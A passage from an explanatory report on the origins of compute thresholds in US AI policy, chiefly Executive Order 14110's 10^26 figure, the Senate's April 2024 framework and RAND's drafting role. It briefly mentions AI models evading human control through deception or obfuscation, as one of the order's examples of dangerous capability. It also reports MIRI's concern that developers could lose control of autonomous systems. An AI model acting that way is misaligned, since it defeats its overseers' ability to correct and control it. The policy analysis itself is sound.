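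The advocates at the Center wanted to give Congress text that it could pass, and a court can't enforce a licensing requirement unless it is clear who needs a licence. Congress could have left that definition to the new agency, consistent with the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, but someone would still have had to choose a test. In CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, Toner and Fist judged that none of the proposals made by companies, lawmakers and advocates in 2023 was yet "shovel-ready".

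### The Senate framework of April 2024

On 16 April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King sent a framework to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group. *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024), published by King's office, describes it as the first congressional framework to deal exclusively with extreme risks from advanced AI. The senators were concerned with biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats.

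AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) contains the text and lists it as enacted, although it was only a proposal. The framework would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations that are either broadly capable and general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators wrote that the figure came from Executive Order 14110 and that officials should review it regularly.

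The duties would follow the life of the model:

1. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware for AI would check who their customers are and report large purchases or uses.
2. A developer would notify the oversight body before starting to train a frontier model. It would have to build in safeguards against the four threats and protect the model from theft.
3. Before release, the developer would submit the model for evaluation and obtain a licence. A low-risk model might get a licence for open release, while a riskier one might be available only to vetted customers.

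Like Heim and Koessler's first filter, the scheme uses compute to trigger the early duties and tests to inform the later decision. But it is stricter because every model above the threshold would need a licence, even if it proved harmless.

The framework was weaker than the order on biological models. The senators adopted the order's threshold of 10^26 operations but not its lower threshold of 10^23 for biological models, and applied 10^26 even to models intended for bioengineering. A biological model trained with 10^24 operations would therefore have fallen under the order's reporting rule but outside the Senate framework, even though biological threats were first on the senators' list. Specialised models seldom need close to 10^26 operations, so the second condition would have covered few models that the general-purpose category missed.

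The framework also covered less than Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed, because GPT-4, their example of a model that needed a licence, was probably well below the new threshold. The four senators wanted to cover only the most advanced models "developed in the future".

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, welcomed the framework but asked for a wider one. Its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) argued that developers might lose control of increasingly autonomous systems, and that the results could be catastrophic even if users meant well. The licence evaluation would not have considered this danger, because the senators limited it to the four threats.

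They left open whether the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency or an interagency committee would do the evaluating. In a later bill, the same four and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, chose a new office within Commerce, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*.

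## How the numbers entered the October 2023 executive order

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, made the figure of 10^26 operations part of US policy. Anthropic had included the figure in its response to the NTIA, part of the Commerce Department, almost five months earlier. The known documents show several ways the figure could have reached the order's drafters, but none identifies who chose it.

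### The figures in section 4.2

Biden left it to the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and computing clusters companies had to report. Until she did, three interim figures applied. They appear in section 4.2(b) of the official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), and cover:

- any model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations"
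- any model trained "using primarily biological sequence data" and more than 10^23 operations
- any computing cluster with a "theoretical maximum computing capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second", if its machines are in one data centre and exchange data at more than 100 gigabits per second

The first two figures are total numbers of operations, and the third is a speed. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024), an Associated Press story, wrongly gives the threshold for models as 10^26 operations per second.

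The order counts integer operations, which are calculations with whole numbers, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by switching to whole-number arithmetic. It counts each operation once, however many bits it handles, instead of using the weighted "bit operations" of the licence memo and the CNAS proposal.

A company's total could still depend on what it counts. The order's definitions cover any "mathematical operation or assignment", and an assignment only stores a value, so a literal count would be higher than the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The order also has no rule for failed runs or for compute used to generate training data.

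In Section 4.2(c), Biden told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that trained a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The 10^26 figure applied again here. Until Commerce set its own conditions, a model counted if it needed more than 10^26 operations and the customer trained it on a cluster that met the 10^20 test. The lower biological figure did not apply. Biden relied on a separate statute for these rules, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

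### How fast a reportable cluster could train a model

A cluster that just meets the order's test would take

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

to reach the threshold for models. That assumes every chip works at full speed. At 40% of full speed, which is more realistic, it would take about 29 days. The drafters may have matched the two figures so that a reportable cluster could finish a reportable model in about a month. Fist and colleagues had proposed something similar when they suggested looking for data centres that could complete a threshold run within a set time. But anyone who picked two round powers of ten could also have arrived at a sensible-looking month by luck.

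A cluster below the reporting threshold can still train a reportable model, but more slowly. Running at 40% of full speed, a cluster with a third of the reportable capacity could reach 10^26 operations in about three months. The company using it would have to report the model but not the cluster. For foreign customers, section 4.2(c) requires a report only if both the model and the cluster meet their thresholds, so a cloud company that rented this smaller cluster to a foreign customer would have nothing to report.

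*The AI Executive Order*, a client guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, equates the reportable cluster with about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The firm assumed that each chip performs 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Clark used almost the same speed for 8-bit operations. The chip normally runs half as fast in 16-bit format, so the firm's figure probably applies only to calculations in which the chip can skip zeros. On Clark's figures, a cluster qualifies with about 50,000 H100s in 8-bit format or 100,000 in 16-bit format. The order doesn't specify a format, so the owner of 70,000 chips could have argued either way, but the phrase "theoretical maximum" favours the faster format and therefore a duty to report.

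Like Narayanan and colleagues, Morrison Foerster expected some companies to stay just below the thresholds, as Nvidia had done with the US limit on chip exports. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists made the same prediction in a TIME article, *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023). He thought this was particularly likely if companies believed the reports might expose their trade secrets.

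### A definition in words beside the numbers

The reports concern "dual-use foundation models", which section 3(k) defines without any amount of compute. Such a model learns from broad data, generally without human labels, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and is useful in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gives three examples:

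- making it substantially easier for non-experts to create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in many targets
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation

A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests.

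The words and the numbers don't cover the same models. Morrison Foerster noticed that the interim figures apply to "any model", while the required disclosures concern only dual-use foundation models. Its explanation was that every model above a figure must also be a dual-use foundation model. That can't be right as a matter of fact, because a model can use a huge amount of compute and still be bad at everything dangerous. Two readings of the law remain. The figures could temporarily replace the definition, or a model might have to meet both tests:

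| Example | Fits the definition? | Above an interim figure? | Reportable if the figures replace the definition? | Reportable if a model must meet both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model, 2 × 10^26 operations, skilled at cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General model, 2 × 10^26 operations, no dangerous skills | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| General model, 5 × 10^25 operations, can guide a novice to a weapon | Yes | No | No | No |
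| Biological model, 5 billion parameters, just over 10^23 operations | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The first reading fits the text better. Companies had to report on "potential" dual-use foundation models, including ones they only planned to train, whose capabilities nobody could yet know. On the second reading, a company would have to report only after finding its model dangerous, so it could delay reporting by delaying the tests. The biological threshold would also not apply to models with too few parameters.

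Neither reading covers the third model in the table, although it is the kind of model the definition describes. Only a new decision by Commerce could have covered it. Paul Scharre of CNAS told Henshall that experts didn't know how to define sufficiently dangerous models, and he called compute a "crude proxy" for capability. ChinaTalk's *AI Executive Order* described the order as offering some technical definitions and then asking Commerce to write a better one.

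### Reports under the Defense Production Act

Section 4.2(a) gave Commerce 90 days to start using the Defense Production Act to require information from companies. A company would have to report any training under way or planned, who held the model's parameters, and how it protected the training and the parameters from theft. It would also have to share the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to find a model's flaws.

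Until the government's standards agency had written guidance on these tests, a company had to report "the results of any red-team testing that the company has conducted" related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. This wording required companies to report tests but not to run them.

The order cites the Defense Production Act but not a specific section. The Institute for Law & AI concluded from the wording and from later Commerce statements that the order relied mainly on section 705, which grants the power to gather information. An earlier order had delegated that power to Commerce. The president can invoke the Act only in support of national defence, but Morrison Foerster pointed out that Congress has defined that term broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure.

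Some critics argued that the Act was meant to promote production, not restrict it. The Institute thought this argument legally weak, and a reporting rule doesn't restrict production anyway. It took the objection that the government was using the power aggressively in peacetime more seriously. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H.W. Bush complained that even industry surveys under section 705 would intrude on the owners and workers of American businesses.

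Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, told Henshall that compulsory disclosure was already a "very aggressive" use of the Act. He doubted that anyone would sue, because nearly all the affected companies were already cooperating voluntarily, but he thought that stopping a company from releasing an unsafe model would be harder to defend in court. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation believed the government could block such a release, and could perhaps even order a company to delete its model. Toner found it "totally unclear" what would happen if a company reported that its model had failed a safety test.

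The order relied on a power to demand information, so companies that crossed the threshold only had to report to the government. A badly chosen threshold would have wasted some companies' time and left officials uninformed about some models, but it would not have banned anything.

According to Commerce's social media posts, which the Institute cites, the department had begun to require reports by 29 January 2024, the day after the 90 days ended. Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts.

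### What documents from before the order show

Anthropic's comment of June 2023 is the closest match to the order's main threshold. It contains the same number in the same unit and proposes a similar duty, to register large training runs in advance. Anthropic sent the comment to the department that Biden later put in charge of the reports. However, an email, a draft or a witness would be needed to show that officials used it.

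The paper by Anderljung and colleagues is harder to use as evidence for the number, because its example of 10^26 may date from the revision of November 2023, after the order was issued. The order's three examples of dangerous abilities match three of the paper's four, the fourth being personalised disinformation. Other people were worried about the same dangers in 2023, so the overlap could come from a common source, and the paper's list may also date from the revision. Still, the similarity makes it likely that somebody who worked on the definition knew the paper or its authors, though it doesn't show that this person also chose the number.

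The undated licence memo, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, matches the order in its legal method more than in its figures:

| | Licence memo | Executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Statute for reports | 50 USC 4555, which is section 705 of the Defense Production Act | The Defense Production Act, with no section named |
| What companies must report | Advanced chips, and perhaps training runs | Models and computing clusters |
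| Example or interim figure for training | 10^27 bit operations | 10^26 operations of any bit length |
| Figure for hardware | 1,000 advanced chips | 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 to 100,000 H100s |
| How the chips are connected | Usually close together, with fast connections | In one data centre, at over 100 gigabits per second |
| Biological data | A separate problem, with no figure | 10^23 operations |
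| Official permission | Licences for hardware, training and release | None |

Some of these similarities mean little. Anyone who wanted to find large training runs would have thought of tracking both the models and the hardware, and engineers have to connect the chips closely for a large run to work well. The choice of statute is more distinctive, because this was a new use of the power. The memo and the order both mention national defence together with critical infrastructure, but the statute's definition of national defence includes critical infrastructure, so the shared wording could have arisen independently.

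The hardware figures are evidence that the drafters did not copy the memo directly. The order's cluster is 50 to 100 times as large as the memo's collection of 1,000 chips. If the drafters worked from the memo, they changed this part completely, perhaps because a reporting duty at 1,000 chips would have covered many owners who were not training the largest models.

The memo's training figure is close to the order's threshold of 10^26 operations, although the units differ. Converted with the weighting from the US chip export controls, the memo's figure is 10^26 ordinary operations to the nearest power of ten, in both 16-bit and 8-bit format. An official could have started from the figure in the memo or the CNAS proposal, replaced the unfamiliar unit with ordinary operations and rounded the result, but no known document shows that this happened.

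*Biden to sign executive order requiring companies building powerful AI models*, a Bloomberg report in the South China Morning Post, describes a leaked 111-page draft of the order dated 23 October. The draft already required developers of powerful AI systems to tell the government how they trained and tested them, so the reporting duty was not a last-minute addition. It is unconfirmed whether the draft had the same figures as the final order.

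### RAND's part in the drafting

There is better evidence that RAND helped to write the order than there is for any other outside organisation. Much of it comes from a December 2023 article in Politico, which Senator Ted Cruz used in a letter to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny. The letter, from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), where Cruz was the senior Republican, gives this account:

1. Matheny openly acknowledged, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped the White House to draft it.
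2. Politico reported that RAND staff, including a senior information scientist, had supplied "substantial" written drafts and had worked particularly on section 4.
3. A RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some of the provisions.

Cruz was hostile to the order. He accused the administration of using AI rules to control what Americans could say, and wrote that the order let officials monitor every company developing, or even considering developing, an AI model. His letter is a poor guide to what the order did, because the 10^26 threshold left out all existing models and nearly all companies. The letter is more useful on RAND's role, since it cites a specific article and includes RAND's reply.

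The two sides agreed that RAND contributed but disagreed about how much it wrote. There is good evidence for that contribution, but not that it included the figures. Section 4 also deals with testing guidelines, cloud customers, critical infrastructure and the government's own cyber defences, so someone could have drafted much of it without working on the thresholds.

Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, the director of RAND's Center for Technology and Security Policy, had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. He did not list the six or connect any of them with a compute threshold. Alstott spoke about six weeks before the order, when officials may already have written much of it. If his recommendations match the order, he may have influenced it or known what was coming because RAND was already helping.

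The letter also describes personal and financial ties. Matheny was one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic, the company that had proposed 10^26 in June. Open Philanthropy, where Muehlhauser worked, gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI. Matheny had worked in the White House until June 2022. While there, he hired Ben Buchanan, who later became Biden's special adviser on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Matheny had founded the research centre CSET, and Buchanan had run one of its projects.

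Given these facts, the number could have passed from Anthropic to Matheny to RAND to Buchanan, but this is only a guess, and neither source indicates that it did. These people could easily have discussed a threshold, but they could also have read Anthropic's public comment. The Washington Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan told the paper that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

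### Why the threshold was above GPT-4

The only explicit explanation from inside the administration is second-hand. Scharre, who attended a virtual briefing before the order's release, told Henshall that an official there had described the aim as a threshold that no current model would meet but that the next generation of leading models probably would. Morrison Foerster repeats this explanation but takes it from Henshall's article, so it isn't independent confirmation.

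The numbers fit. Henshall cites Epoch AI's finding that the compute used to train AI models had been doubling every six months. If the largest models continued at this rate from GPT-4's release in March 2023, they would reach each possible threshold as follows:

| Threshold | Compared with the estimate for GPT-4 | When the largest model would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About half | Already reached |
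| 10^26 | 4.8 times | Spring 2024 |
| 10^27 | 48 times | Around the end of 2025 |

For someone who wanted a power of ten that would exempt GPT-4 and cover its successors, 10^26 was the only good choice. This supports the official's explanation but weakens the case that the drafters copied the figure from Anthropic, because people with the same aim and the same estimate for GPT-4 would have chosen it independently. A less obvious number, such as 3 × 10^25, would have been much stronger evidence of a common source.

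Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* calls the threshold "arbitrary". It was arbitrary as a measure of danger, since the official did not claim that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations, but it was a reasonable way to learn about new models before they reached the public. A threshold that none of their products reached would also have been easier for any companies reluctant to cooperate to accept, much as the voluntary commitments of July had been. That may have mattered to the White House, though the official did not mention it.

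The next generation of models took longer to arrive than the trend suggested. In 2024 the Associated Press reported that no publicly available model met the test in California's Senate Bill 1047, which combined the same compute figure with a minimum cost, though some companies had probably started to build one. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told the agency that people had proposed the compute measure in "good faith" before the order, but that it was already becoming obsolete as developers did more with smaller models.

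In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan recalled that he and others were convinced of compute's importance before they joined the administration, and that they spent 2021 and 2022 preparing the chip export controls. Officials with that background would have needed little persuading that training compute was worth measuring, so a compute threshold is unsurprising. But their background doesn't explain why the threshold was 10^26 operations rather than 10^25 or 10^27.

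### The separate figure for biological models

The threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower than the main one, and its origin is even less clear. It applies to models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as those of DNA or proteins. ChinaTalk suggested that such models might, for example, make it possible to design new synthetic viruses.

A much lower figure makes sense because a model that learns only biology doesn't need the compute that a general model uses for law, poetry and programming. Anderljung and colleagues had left specialised systems to other laws. The licence memo warned that a few types of data could speed up specific threats, including the design of biological weapons, and called for the government to deal with them separately. The order put both kinds of model in the same reporting scheme. These arguments support a lower threshold, but not 10^23 in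 particular. The main figures proposed that spring and summer were for general models, so the biological figure has no obvious forerunner.

It is also a small amount of compute by the standards of large AI companies. GPT-3 used about three times as much in 2020. A thousand A100 chips running at 40% of their top speed could perform 10^23 operations in about nine days, and a cluster large enough to require reporting under the order could do it in 17 minutes at full speed. A run of this size would cost about $104,000 to $521,000 at the low and high prices used earlier for 10^26 operations.

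One of the main arguments for a high compute threshold, that anyone who crosses it can afford to comply, doesn't apply to biology. A start-up with a few million dollars could have crossed the threshold for biological models. University researchers could have too, but section 4.2(a) requires reports on models only from "companies", while it requires reports on computing clusters from individuals and other organisations as well. A university might therefore have had to report its computing cluster but not a biological model trained there.

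The official's explanation of the main threshold does not apply to the biological one either. By July 2024, Hooker had identified at least one biological model trained with six times the threshold amount of compute. If that model was already finished in October 2023, the drafters had set the threshold below what an existing model had used, either on purpose or because they didn't know about it. If they did it on purpose, they presumably thought that some existing biological models deserved attention.

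Because the biological threshold covers only models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, the mix of training data can determine whether a company has to report a model. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^24 operations on data that is 60% biological sequences and 40% scientific text. It has to report the model, which is ten times over the biological threshold. If it adds enough text to bring the biological share down to 40%, only the main threshold applies, and the model is a hundred times below it, though it might have learned just as much biology. The order defines "synthetic biology" and "omics" but not "biological sequence data", and it doesn't specify whether to measure the share in tokens, bytes or training time.

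### Records that could settle the question

Earlier drafts of the order would be the most useful evidence. If the figures in the 23 October draft differ from those in the final order, somebody changed them in the last week, and officials' messages from those days should show why. If they are the same, the relevant records would be from the summer. The biological figure may be easier to trace, because fewer people were proposing one.

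RAND's drafts would show whether it supplied the thresholds or only the reporting requirement around them. Cruz gave RAND until 27 September 2024 to explain its role in detail and name everyone who had worked on the order. A full reply would identify the people to ask. Alstott's testimony would show whether any of his six recommendations included a compute figure.

Government notes on the comments sent to the NTIA could show whether anyone passed Anthropic's figure to the White House. The Washington Examiner obtained the papers on Buchanan's hiring through a freedom-of-information request, and Commerce's emails about section 4.2(b) might be available the same way. Buchanan discussed the reporting rules in *All Things AI*, a Geopolitics Decanted interview recorded at the White House, but the published summary does not mention how officials chose the numbers.

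A copy of *Frontier AI Regulation* dated July 2023 would show whether the paper's 10^26 example was public more than three months before the order. If that copy doesn't include 10^26, the figure in later versions may have come from the order, and Anthropic's comment would be the only known public proposal of 10^26 from before the order.
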